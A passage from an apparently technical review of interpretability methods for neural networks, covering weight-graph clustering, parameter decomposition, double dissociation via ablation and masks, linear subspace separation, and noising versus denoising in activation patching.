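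The linear restriction would be supported if, across many tasks, rotations predicted the network's behaviour on new kinds of input as well as more flexible maps do. A single variable in a pretrained language model could show that the restriction is too strict. A non-linear map would have to isolate the variable when no rotation did, the resulting algorithm would have to correctly predict mistakes that the network makes without intervention, and the same map would have to fail on a random network. The onion code suggests looking for such a variable where a language model has to keep several items of the same type in order, which language models often have to do.

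## Modules found in the weights

In the tests described so far, researchers start with a concept and check whether some component carries it. They can also work in the opposite direction, by dividing a network into groups of neurons that connect strongly to each other and weakly to the rest, and then studying what each group does. The simplest version uses only the weights, so it doesn't need a high-level model, an alignment map or inputs.

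### Cutting a network into groups

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat each neuron as a node in a graph and each weight as an edge, whose strength is the weight's absolute value. They score a division of the neurons into groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$ by its normalised cut,

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}.$$

The numerator is the total strength of the edges that leave a group. The denominator adds the strengths of all edges at each neuron in the group, so it counts edges inside the group twice. Each fraction is the share of a group's connections that lead outside, and a low sum across groups means the groups are well separated.

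Take four nodes in a row, with an edge of strength 5 between a and b, 1 between b and c, and 5 between c and d.

| Split | Strength of the edges cut | Volumes | Normalised cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} and {c, d} | 1 | 11 and 11 | 1/11 + 1/11 = 2/11 |
| {a} and {b, c, d} | 5 | 5 and 17 | 5/5 + 5/17 = 1.29 |
| {a, c} and {b, d} | 11 | 11 and 11 | 11/11 + 11/11 = 2 |

The best split keeps the two strong edges intact. Dividing by volume also stops a method from scoring well by cutting off one weakly connected neuron, because all of that neuron's connections lead outside, which makes its fraction 1.

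A real network has too many possible splits to try them all, so Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering, which finds a good split but not necessarily the best one. It looks for ways to number the nodes so that each node's number is close to the average of its neighbours' numbers, weighted by edge strength. In the example, the numbers (6, 5, −5, −6) work well. Node b has the number 5, and its neighbours average (5 × 6 − 1 × 5)/6 = 4.17. The difference is a sixth of b's own number, as it is for the other three nodes, so the list is an eigenvector of the graph's normalised Laplacian with eigenvalue 1/6. Its positive and negative entries separate {a, b} from {c, d}. To find $k$ groups, the method takes the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, which give every neuron $k$ coordinates. The k-means algorithm then groups neurons with similar coordinates.

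Almost any network with uneven weights can be split in a way that looks fairly good. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffle the weights within each layer, cluster the shuffled network in the same way, and repeat this many times. Shuffling keeps each layer's weights but randomizes their arrangement, so a cut is evidence of learned structure only if it is lower than the cuts found in the shuffled networks.

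### Trained networks and their shuffled versions

An earlier paper, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), reports this comparison for small image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The images were handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and greyscale photographs (CIFAR-10). Training ended with pruning, which removed 90% of the weights. Half of the networks were also trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero. The researchers divided each network into four groups and compared it with 320 shuffled versions.

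| Training | Average cut | Average cut after shuffling | Networks with a lower cut than all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST, dropout | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST, dropout | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

Untrained networks had cut values between 2.3 and 2.45. Dropout made the groups more distinct on every dataset, which is surprising because dropout discourages neurons from relying on only a few others. Without dropout, five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks were less clusterable than all of their shuffled versions.

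The differences are statistically clear but small. A cut of 2.0 over four groups means that, on average, half of a group's connection strength goes to other groups, and even the best figure in the table corresponds to 43%. The paper describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Another experiment in the 2020 paper gives a reason not to assume that such groups correspond to concepts. It used images of random noise with random labels. Networks trained on 60,000 of these images couldn't learn the labels, and after pruning they were no more clusterable than their shuffled versions. Networks trained without dropout on 3,000 images memorised the labels. All ten had lower cuts than all their shuffles, and their cuts averaged 1.88, the same as for Fashion-MNIST without dropout. Learning therefore seems to produce the groups, but a network can form them while learning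 a task that involves no nameable concept.

The 2021 paper, one of two that replaced the earlier one, uses twelve groups and a wider range of networks. In convolutional networks, it treats each channel (a filter applied across the whole image) as a node. VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 were usually no more clusterable than their shuffled versions unless training included both dropout and pruning. But six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, were reliably more clusterable than 99 out of 100 shuffled versions.

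Filan and colleagues also trained networks on a task meant to encourage modules. These networks saw two digits side by side and had to give the last digit of their sum, so processing each half separately should help. Other networks saw two images of the same digit and only had to name it. Relative to their shuffled versions, the networks trained on sums were more clusterable than those trained to name digits, but their absolute cuts were no lower. This is some evidence that the structure of a task affects the structure of the weights.

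A tiny, nearly disconnected group can also push the score close to zero. This happened in some networks, and Filan and colleagues retrained them because the score no longer reflected how most of the network was organised.

### Do the groups have functions?

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether groups like these do identifiable jobs. They start from an ideal case in which the network needs every sub-task and a different group performs each one. In that case, removing a group should damage performance, which they call importance, and the neurons in a group should respond to the same input features, which they call coherence.

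They measured a group's importance by ablating it. To measure coherence, they used feature visualisation, which constructs an image that activates chosen neurons as strongly as possible. Because different layers represent different things, they divided each group by layer and compared each part with 19 random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layer.

A group that ranks $r$th among these 20 sets gets the value $p = (r - 0.5)/20$, so the top rank gives 0.025. Hod and colleagues combine the values for a network's $n$ groups into

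$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i ,$$

which averages 0.98 if the groups are no different from random sets. The logarithm gives high ranks a lot of influence. Suppose that a quarter of the groups rank first and the rest rank 14th. The score is then 1.22, although 13 of the 19 random sets beat the typical group.

The groups were important more often than random sets, but not always more important on average. These findings are compatible because some groups matter a great deal and many may not. The results for coherence were more consistent, but only for features other than the class label, so the groups weren't simply detectors for the categories the networks had learned to recognise.

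Hod and colleagues grouped neurons using the network's weights and also using correlations between activations. In a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, the activation-based groups had coherence scores above 2. High scores are partly expected for these groups, because neurons whose activations rise and fall together should be easy to activate with a single image. Coherence in groups based only on weights is better evidence, since the clustering used no inputs. Neither test identifies a group's sub-task, and an important group may have several. Ruling out multiple sub-tasks requires finding damage that affects one function but spares another, and other damage that does the reverse.

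*Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022), a later workshop paper, describes image classifiers as often "highly clusterable and locally specialized". This is compatible with the earlier remark about monolithic networks if "highly" means compared with random arrangements.

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built modular structure into toy networks and tested whether the modules developed specialised functions. In the preprint, first posted in 2021, they reported that structural modularity guarantees specialisation only at extreme levels. In the published version, in *Nature Communications*, they still conclude that it doesn't generally guarantee specialisation.

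In the image classifiers of the 2020 paper, about half of the connection strength was between groups. The networks are too different for a precise comparison, but this is not an extreme level of modularity, so the clusters alone are not evidence of separate functions. They could still be useful places to look for such functions.

"Function" is also ambiguous. Suppose one neuron responds to plural subjects and promotes "are", another responds to plural subjects and promotes "their", and a third responds to "you" and promotes "are". Grouping neurons by what activates them puts the first two together, while grouping them by what they affect puts the first and third together. Richard Lange, David Rolnick and Konrad Kording compared the two approaches in small networks in 2022. Different measures of what activates a neuron tended to produce similar groups, as did different measures of what it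 affects, but there was little agreement between the two kinds. Anyone who claims that a group of neurons forms a module for a concept should therefore specify whether the concept activates the group or is what the group contributes to the output.

### Splitting the weights instead of the neurons

A graph of weights includes every connection, whether or not the network uses it on a given input. Two functions can share the same neurons without interfering if they never run at the same time, but in the graph they would form a single group. Parameter decomposition avoids this by dividing the weights themselves into parts and identifying which parts the network needs for each input.

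Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum,

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta .$$

Each term $u_c v_c^\top$ is a subcomponent. It measures the incoming activations along one direction, $v_c$, and writes the result along another, $u_c$. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. $\Delta$ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents leave out, and training keeps it small.

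A matrix has endless decompositions of this kind, so Bushnaq and colleagues use ablation to choose one. A second network estimates each subcomponent's causal importance $g_c$, between 0 and 1, at every token. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1 .$$

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays fully on. One with an importance of 0 can be anywhere between off and on, depending on $r_c$, and training penalises any resulting change in the model's output. Training draws some values of $r_c$ at random and finds others through an adversarial search for the combination that changes the output most. Further penalties favour decompositions in which few subcomponents are important at any one token and each is important on as few tokens as possible.

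The output has to stay the same under every combination of these ablations, including those that remove only some of the unimportant subcomponents. Suppose three subcomponents contribute 4, 2 and −2 to an output. Removing the last two together leaves the total at 4, but removing only one of them changes it to 2 or 6, so both count as important under this rule.

The stricter rule also excludes a decomposition that works like a lookup table, with a separate subcomponent that reproduces the right output for each input and all the others labeled unimportant on that input. Switching some of the others back on would ruin the output. Flexible alignment maps allow a similar trick, as the theorem in the previous section shows, but here the researchers test many combinations of the subcomponents labeled unimportant.

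### Results in a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 were important at each token. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use, counted somewhat differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate an MLP's computation, used more features whenever more were available. The decomposition thus seems to avoid the feature splitting that affects autoencoders.

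The ablation results are weaker. With random values of $r_c$, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, which the original model had reached after 27% of its training. The adversary did far more damage. The divergence between the original and altered outputs, where 0 means no change, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this but don't think that complete robustness is desirable, because an adversary can also exploit random noise in otherwise inactive parts of the network.

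Many subcomponents have recognisable roles. In one attention layer, a subcomponent that responds to forms of "to be" interacts with one that responds to "it" and another that responds to words such as "there" and "it" when a form of "to be" is likely to follow. Two other subcomponents together make the model attend to recent tokens. Their weights are spread over several attention heads, so analysing one head at a time would have split up this mechanism. Ablating one of the two greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating other subcomponents of the same matrix had little effect.

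For example, in the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserves this prediction. Without the adversary, they needed only six, which form two pathways. One pathway carries information about gender from "princess" to "lost", and the other responds to the verb and promotes a pronoun. With only these six switched on, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

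The six subcomponents are sufficient to produce the behaviour when everything else is off, but the adversary could reduce the probability to below 0.0005 by partly switching on the rest. A search that included the adversary kept 150 subcomponents, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim to understand them all. The six don't account for what keeps competing predictions down when the rest of the model is running. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have the same weakness, since most methods for finding them don't use an adversary.

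The gender pathway also shows that dividing up the weights doesn't guarantee one concept per part. One of its subcomponents is important in text about women, including female names, but also in unrelated contexts, perhaps mainly scientific ones. Elsewhere, some subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations, one when the activations along $v_c$ were positive and the other when they were negative.

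Bushnaq and colleagues ran an editing experiment as a test outside the training objective. They chose a subcomponent that is important at the start of emoticons and changed its output direction so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same matrix on 947 examples also worked, with fewer side effects. With only ten examples, fine-tuning did better on nearby text but worse on text in general. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge picking a favourable case.

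### Whether unrelated parts interact

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that subcomponents with unrelated functions should rarely interact. Suppose one MLP both looks up which city the Eiffel Tower is in and adds months. The two computations share a layer of nonlinear neurons, so if they interacted there, each could corrupt the other's result, and training should discourage such errors. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore consider it unlikely that thousands of subcomponents combine in complicated ways, which could make the model hopeless to understand even if each subcomponent had a clear role.

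The argument is plausible, but it applies only to functions that are active at the same time. If a text about Paris never requires adding months, the two computations can use the same neurons without interfering with each other. The argument also leaves out subcomponents that are nearly always active, which Bushnaq and colleagues expect to interact with almost everything.

They roughly measured possible interactions between the subcomponents that feed an MLP's neurons. The score for a pair is the product of two overlaps, one in the neurons the two subcomponents write to and one in the tokens on which they are strongly active. For example, suppose that two subcomponents each write equally to two neurons and share one of them, so their neuron overlap is 0.5. If the second is active on a tenth of the tokens on which the first is active, and equally strongly, the score is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. A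 subcomponent's score with itself is always 1.

Most scores were much smaller than 1. Many of the large ones were between subcomponents in the same cluster or involved a few subcomponents that overlapped with nearly all the others. The second layer had unusually many large scores, which Bushnaq and colleagues take as a possible sign that the decomposition went wrong there.

Part of this pattern may come from the method. Training favours subcomponents that are important on few tokens, which keeps most overlaps small. The clustering algorithm groups subcomponents that are important on the same tokens, so high scores within clusters are expected. Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest that training may favour parts that interact little, because it's hard to make many subcomponents removable if they depend on each other. Comparing these scores with those from decomposing a network with shuffled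 weights would help show how much of the pattern comes from the method rather than from what the model learned.

The score also doesn't measure whether an interaction changes the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues did measure effects on the output for one related pair of subcomponents, which both help predict a closing angle bracket. Ablating one lowered the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.158, ablating the other lowered it to 0.243, and ablating both lowered it to 0.046. The separate reductions sum to 0.693, more than the original probability, so the effects can't be additive. The same experiment on pairs with unrelated functions would test the argument directly.

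## Modules found by selective damage

Hod and colleagues measured a group's importance. A stricter approach defines a module by its function, as a part whose removal eliminates one of the network's abilities and leaves another intact. Sun and Guyon (2023) point out in *Modularity in Deep Learning* that none of the many definitions of a module is universally accepted, but this one has the advantage that researchers can test it by ablation.

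### Double dissociation

Damage that impairs one ability but spares another is not enough to show that the two depend on separate modules. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) illustrates this with a person who has a damaged knee and may walk normally but be unable to run. Walking and running both need the knee, but running strains it more, so running fails first.

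Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs function A and spares B, while damage to another part does the reverse. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example. Damage to Broca's area impairs speech production, and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension. If comprehension were just the harder task, it should be impaired first in both groups of patients.

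Neurons that respond more during one task than another are weaker evidence, because the network may not depend on them. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained ten recurrent networks to report the direction of either motion or colour evidence, depending on a context signal. One direction in activation space accounted for 77% of the variance in the motion evidence, and another for 76% in the colour evidence, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

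Double dissociations can mislead too. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated an early computer chip and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time, checking whether each of three video games would still start. Of these removals, 1,565 had no effect, 1,560 stopped every game, and 385 stopped one or two. Two transistors that each stop only one game, a different one in each case, meet the criterion for a double dissociation, but neither is specialised for its game. They belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that only one of the games happened to need. The specificity scores described earlier have the same weakness, because they depend on which control behaviours are tested.

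Damage to the same place can produce both halves of a double dissociation. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, found a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words in a network with no separate parts for them. Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simpler network, with one set of connections from spelling to meaning and another among the features of meaning. They trained ten networks on 80 words, made ten copies of each and removed between 10% and 80% of one set of connections at random. Damage to the spelling connections usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies did worse on concrete words. Someone who examined only two of the copies could have wrongly inferred that concrete and abstract words had separate modules.

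Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, describes the step from a double dissociation to separate modules as an inference to the best explanation, so other explanations remain possible. Chater goes further and denies that, as a general principle, double dissociation can reliably reveal cognitive structure. Researchers who study artificial networks are in a better position than neuropsychologists, because they can repeat the damage many times and compare it with random damage of the same size.

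### Learned weight masks

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for functional modules among individual weights. Two functions can use the same neurons but different weights, so grouping neurons might miss the separation between them.

Their method freezes a trained network and gives each weight $w_i$ a trainable score $l_i$. The probability of keeping the weight is the sigmoid $\sigma(l_i)$, which starts at 0.9. Training repeatedly samples a mask $b$ of 0s and 1s and minimises

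$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(w \odot b) + \alpha \sum_i l_i$$

on examples of one function, where $w \odot b$ multiplies each weight by its entry in the mask. The second term lowers every score, so a weight should survive only if the function needs it. Rounding to 0 or 1 has no useful gradient, so training borrows the gradient of a smooth version. At the end, the weights with a probability above one half form the module. The masks contain only 0s and 1s because rescaling weights could create a function that the network didn't have.

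To test a module, Csordás and colleagues inverted the mask, removing the weights it kept and keeping the rest. They asked whether networks use separate weights for different functions and reuse the same weights when a function occurs twice. One task was to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, with the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The other was to compute $a+b$ and $c+d$ with separate inputs and outputs, where one adder could do both sums. They used a feedforward network and a recurrent one (an LSTM).

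| Network | Functions | Weights removed | Accuracy on the first | Accuracy on the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | $a+b$, $c+d$ | First | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | $a+b$, $c+d$ | Second | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | $a+b$, $c+d$ | First | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | $a+b$, $c+d$ | Second | 99% | 2% |
| Feedforward | Addition, multiplication | First | 13% | 69% |
| Feedforward | Addition, multiplication | Second | 20% | 17% |
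| LSTM | Addition, multiplication | First | 2% | 6% |
| LSTM | Addition, multiplication | Second | 1% | 2% |

The clearest double dissociation is between two instances of addition. Addition and multiplication don't doubly dissociate in either network. In the feedforward network, removing the addition weights leaves multiplication largely intact, but removing the multiplication weights ruins both. Multiplication uses 3.8 times as many weights, so removing them does much more damage.

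Csordás and colleagues found less overlap between addition and multiplication in the hidden layers than at the input and output. They conclude that networks tend to specialise but not to reuse modules, and that sharing depends more on where a function's inputs and outputs are than on what it computes. The inverted masks make the case for specialisation look weak. The masks also show that a double dissociation can establish that two processes are separate without establishing that they do different things.

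The lack of reuse doesn't seem to come from the method. When Csordás and colleagues edited a network so that its hidden layers received both sums in the same form, the two masks overlapped almost perfectly in those layers. To check whether masking creates new functions, they also masked about half of the layers and left the others whole. Most networks worked nearly as well as before, so the masked layers still produced what the unmasked layers needed. The exception was a very large feedforward network on the double-addition task.

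However, a mask may find only one of several routes. When the researchers left the input and output layers intact and removed a sum's weights only from the hidden layers, accuracy on both sums was still around 90%. The penalty on unnecessary weights had kept the backup routes out of the module. Redundancy causes this problem for any test of necessity.

In image classifiers, masks trained on nine of ten classes reduced accuracy on the tenth by 40% to 60% in a small network and by almost 100% in some cases in a 110-layer one, while accuracy on the other nine hardly changed. Because this held for every class, any two classes doubly dissociate, meaning that either can be impaired while the other is largely spared. The preserved accuracy on the nine classes is less surprising than the loss on the tenth, since the mask was trained to protect those nine.

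Another experiment used commands such as "jump twice", which the network had to translate into "JUMP JUMP". Csordás and colleagues trained networks on all the commands, then trained masks on a set in which "jump" appeared only by itself. The weights kept by the masks did much worse on combinations with "jump", although the set still contained the same combinations with other verbs. The researchers take this as evidence that the networks had learned particular combinations instead of a general rule. The networks were small, so the result may not apply to current language models.

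### Neurons, rotations and other linear maps

Two functions can also occupy separate subspaces while sharing every neuron. Saha and colleagues look for such subspaces with a matrix $Q$ that turns a layer's activations $h$ into three blocks of coordinates:

$$Qh = (z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{rest}}).$$

The blocks $z_A$ and $z_B$ should serve functions A and B, and $z_{\text{rest}}$ holds everything else. They compare three families of matrices, each of which contains the one before:

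- Permutations only reorder the neurons, so each block is a set of whole neurons.
- Orthogonal matrices rotate the activations, so the blocks are subspaces at right angles to each other.
- General invertible matrices allow any angle between the subspaces and can also stretch some directions more than others. A limit on the condition number, the ratio of the greatest stretch to the smallest, restricts how far they can go.

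To ablate A, one computes $z = Qh$, sets $z_A$ to zero and applies $Q^{-1}$. Suppose two neurons hold $(a+b,\, b)$, and later layers compute $a$ by subtracting the second from the first and take $b$ from the second. Removing $a$ alone should leave $(b, b)$. The matrix that maps $(h_1, h_2)$ to $(h_1 - h_2,\, h_2)$ gives $a$ and $b$ their own coordinates, so zeroing the first coordinate and mapping back leaves $(b, b)$. A rotation can remove $a$ only by deleting the direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves both neurons at $b + a/2$. Later layers then get zero for $a$, as intended, but $b + a/2$ instead of $b$.

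Let $\Delta_A^{\text{sel}}$ be the drop in accuracy on task A after ablating A's own subspace, and $\Delta_A^{\text{col}}$ the collateral drop on A after ablating B's. The double dissociation index is

$$\text{DDI} = \max\!\big(\min(\Delta_A^{\text{sel}}, \Delta_B^{\text{sel}}) - \max(\Delta_A^{\text{col}}, \Delta_B^{\text{col}}),\; 0\big).$$

The index subtracts the larger unintended effect from the smaller intended one, much as isolation scores penalise a swap that changes the wrong attribute. In the motion and colour networks, accuracy was 87.2% on both tasks. Ablating the motion subspace of a general linear map lowered motion accuracy to 50.8% and colour accuracy to 83.6%. Ablating the colour subspace lowered colour accuracy to 55.8% and motion accuracy to 84.6%. The index is therefore $0.314 - 0.036 = 0.278$. This is a stronger result than it looks, because a network that guesses between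 two answers is right half of the time. If ablation can do no worse than guessing, the index can't exceed about 0.37 here.

In the main experiment, each network had 256 neurons and learned eleven tasks. Saha and colleagues concentrated on two tasks that share no computation. "Anti" requires responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and "DM1" requires reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and others used tanh, which keeps activations between −1 and 1. Earlier work had found clusters of specialised neurons with softplus but not with tanh.

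| Subspaces made of | DDI with softplus | DDI with tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Whole neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated directions | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear directions | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The whole-neuron rows use neurons selected by how much more their activity varies in one task than in the other. By this measure, 30% of the tanh neurons were specialised, but ablating those for one task harmed the other so much that the index was zero. A learned selection of neurons reached only 0.08. The tanh networks therefore keep the two tasks partly separate, but in directions that don't line up with neurons. In the motion and colour networks, rotations failed as well, and only general linear maps produced a double dissociation.

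Training rewarded each subspace for containing enough information for a simple linear readout to give the right answers, not for the effects of ablation. The ablation results are therefore a more independent test than a DAS subspace's score on the kind of swap it was trained to pass. There was still some selection, because Saha and colleagues kept the saved version that did best on a stand-in for the index and started the general linear search from the best rotation. The linear scores of 0.70 and 0.47 also match the best results across all the subspace sizes and condition-number limits they tried. Flexible maps were therefore likely to score at least as well as strict ones, so the evidence is the size of the gap between 0.00 and 0.37.

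### Content and style, syntax and meaning

For vision and language models, Saha and colleagues tested the subspaces by nearest-neighbour retrieval. They didn't ablate a subspace to check whether the model lost an ability. Their results therefore show how separately information can be read out of the activations, which is a weaker claim than a double dissociation.

The vision data combined photographs with the styles of paintings. Training used 800 photographs in 800 styles and pulled together images that shared a photograph in one subspace and images that shared a style in the other. The test set combined 100 new photographs with 100 new styles, so each image had 99 others with its content and 99 with its style. For each image, the researchers found its 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace. The style ratio divides the share of style matches in the style subspace by the share in the content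 subspace, and the content ratio does the reverse. A ratio of 1 means no separation. These are the results for Swin-Base, a vision transformer:

| Subspaces made of | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Whole neurons | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotated directions | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| General linear directions | 16.1 | 5.3 |

The separation is far from complete. When only the closest match counted, the style subspace found with a general linear map still retrieved content matches 69% as often as the content subspace did. Most other vision models showed the same pattern, but the ResNet family hardly separated content from style under any map.

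The language experiment used paraphrases, which keep a sentence's meaning, and sentences with the same grammatical template but different words. Here the score is the share of one subspace's retrieval accuracy that the other subspace loses, so 0 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. In Pythia-410M, the scores for syntax were 0.33 with whole neurons, 0.85 with rotations and 0.94 with general linear maps. The scores for meaning were 0.16, 0.67 and 0.66, so general linear maps did no better than rotations. The paper's text attributes these figures to GPT-2 XL, but the table's caption and the appendix show that they belong to Pythia-410M. GPT-2 XL's scores with general linear maps were 0.95 for syntax and 0.79 for meaning.

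The label "meaning" is open to doubt because, as Saha and colleagues acknowledge, paraphrases often share words, so a subspace that mostly recorded vocabulary could also retrieve them. The syntax result is more convincing, since sentences with the same template shared almost no words at the same positions. Both results use an average over all the tokens in a sentence, which the language model never computes, so an ablation experiment would have to act on the separate tokens.

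### Revealing modules or making them

A general linear map on 256 neurons has 65,536 adjustable numbers. It is much less flexible than the functions used in the theorem that some invertible map fits any algorithm, but it might still create a separation that the network doesn't have. Saha and colleagues ran several controls for this.

The first kind uses tasks that share computation, such as DM1 with a delay between the stimuli and DM1 with irrelevant stimuli that the network had to ignore. Neither gave an index above 0.052 when paired with ordinary DM1, even at the best settings, so the search doesn't split every pair of differently named tasks.

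In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps averaged 0.261. Random maps with exactly the same amounts of stretching averaged 0.0009, so flexibility without a search does not explain the result. Maps trained on shuffled answers are a better control because they repeat the search, and they averaged 0.010. Together with the ablations, these results make it hard to attribute the double dissociation to the map alone. However, ablating everything outside the two subspaces lowered accuracy on both tasks from 87% to about 72%, so the separation is partial and both tasks also rely on activity outside those subspaces.

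The controls for retrieval are less decisive. Shuffling the content and style labels brought both ratios close to 1, so the search doesn't produce a separation for arbitrary labels. In a set of stylised handwritten digits, the search separated content from style but failed to separate an image's exact content from its category. No method could have made the second separation, because the exact content determines the category.

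Neither control accounts for stretching. Suppose a subspace has one coordinate in which content varies by about 1 and another in which style varies by about 10. The nearest neighbours will mostly share a style. Multiplying the content coordinate by 100 makes them share content, although the subspace contains the same information. Stretching doesn't affect ablation, because $Q^{-1}$ undoes it. Some of the learned vision maps had condition numbers around 10,000, so part of their advantage over rotations may come from amplifying weak signals. Rotations can't amplify signals, so their ratios of 7.2 and 2.6 are safer evidence.

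Saha and colleagues also didn't run the vision and language searches on untrained networks. Images in the same style share colours and textures before any network processes them, and a network with random weights would probably preserve some of that information. The earlier experiments in which untrained Pythia models scored 100% used more flexible maps, but they are still a reason to check how much of the separation comes from training.

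## How components interact

The experiments in the previous section remove one component from an otherwise intact network and use the damage to measure what that component does. The damage may be quite different if another component has also changed. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the usual one-component measurement is the sum of two quantities, only one of which is due to the component alone.

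### Noising and denoising

They compare two prompts. The clean prompt is an ordinary indirect object sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The corrupted prompt uses the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to", so no name occurs twice. A researcher can swap a component's value between the two in either direction:

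- Noising runs the network on the clean prompt and gives the component its corrupted value. The resulting loss is the natural indirect effect (NIE).
- Denoising runs the network on the corrupted prompt and gives the component its clean value. The resulting gain is the pure indirect effect (PIE).

Both are interchange interventions, with the base and the source exchanged. Let $Y(m, r)$ be the output, for example Mary's lead over John, where $m$ is 1 if the component has its clean value and 0 if it has its corrupted one, and $r$ does the same for the prompt that the rest of the network runs on. Then

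$$\text{NIE} = Y(1,1) - Y(0,1), \qquad \text{PIE} = Y(1,0) - Y(0,0),$$

and the difference between them is the interaction effect,

$$\text{INT} = Y(1,1) - Y(0,1) - Y(1,0) + Y(0,0), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}.$$

INT is the amount by which the component's effect changes when the rest of the network switches from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Most studies use noising, so their scores include it. (Judea Pearl's original definition, from 2001, gives the name "natural indirect effect" to what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the PIE, so the terms need checking from paper to paper.)

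Two logic gates show how large the difference can be. Each gate has two inputs, A and B, which are both on in the clean run and both off in the corrupted run. In the table, A is the input being tested, so B is "the rest".

| Gate | $Y(1,1)$ | $Y(0,1)$ | $Y(1,0)$ | $Y(0,0)$ | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

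Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use AND and OR gates to compare noising and denoising. Noising one input at a time finds both inputs of an AND gate but neither input of an OR gate, because when input A is noised, input B keeps the OR gate's output on. Denoising does the opposite. It misses the inputs of an AND gate because denoising A changes nothing while B is still off.

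### When the interaction disappears

If the later layers simply add the component's contribution to everyone else's, then $Y(m, r) = f(m) + g(r)$ and the four terms of INT cancel. The residual stream is a sum, but the layers that read it are nonlinear. For a smooth network, Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B .$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the component and joins the residual stream at the same point. The matrix $\bar{H}$ holds the second derivatives of the final output, averaged over the region between the four runs. If the later computation is linear in that region, $\bar{H}$ is zero. Otherwise the possible size of the interaction grows with the sizes of both changes.

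If a network multiplies two numbers, and both numbers go from 0 in the corrupted run to 1 in the clean run, the network behaves like an AND gate and the whole NIE is interaction. If both numbers go from 0.9 to 1, the NIE is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, the PIE is 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, and the interaction is only 0.01.

The choice of corrupted prompt therefore affects how far the two measures agree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all GPT-2 small's attention heads by each measure and correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. For subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ by one word, the correlation was 0.996. For indirect objects, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt exchanged the two names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names fell to 0.15.

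This is reassuring about the agreement experiments described earlier, which also compare prompts that differ in one noun's number. But similar prompts can hide relevant heads. When the prompts differ only by swapping the two names, four heads that help detect the repeated name drop out of the top 26 by NIE, including one that ranks second with unrelated names. The repeated name is presumably in the same position in both prompts, so a head that records its position would record the same thing in both.

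### The circuit for indirect objects

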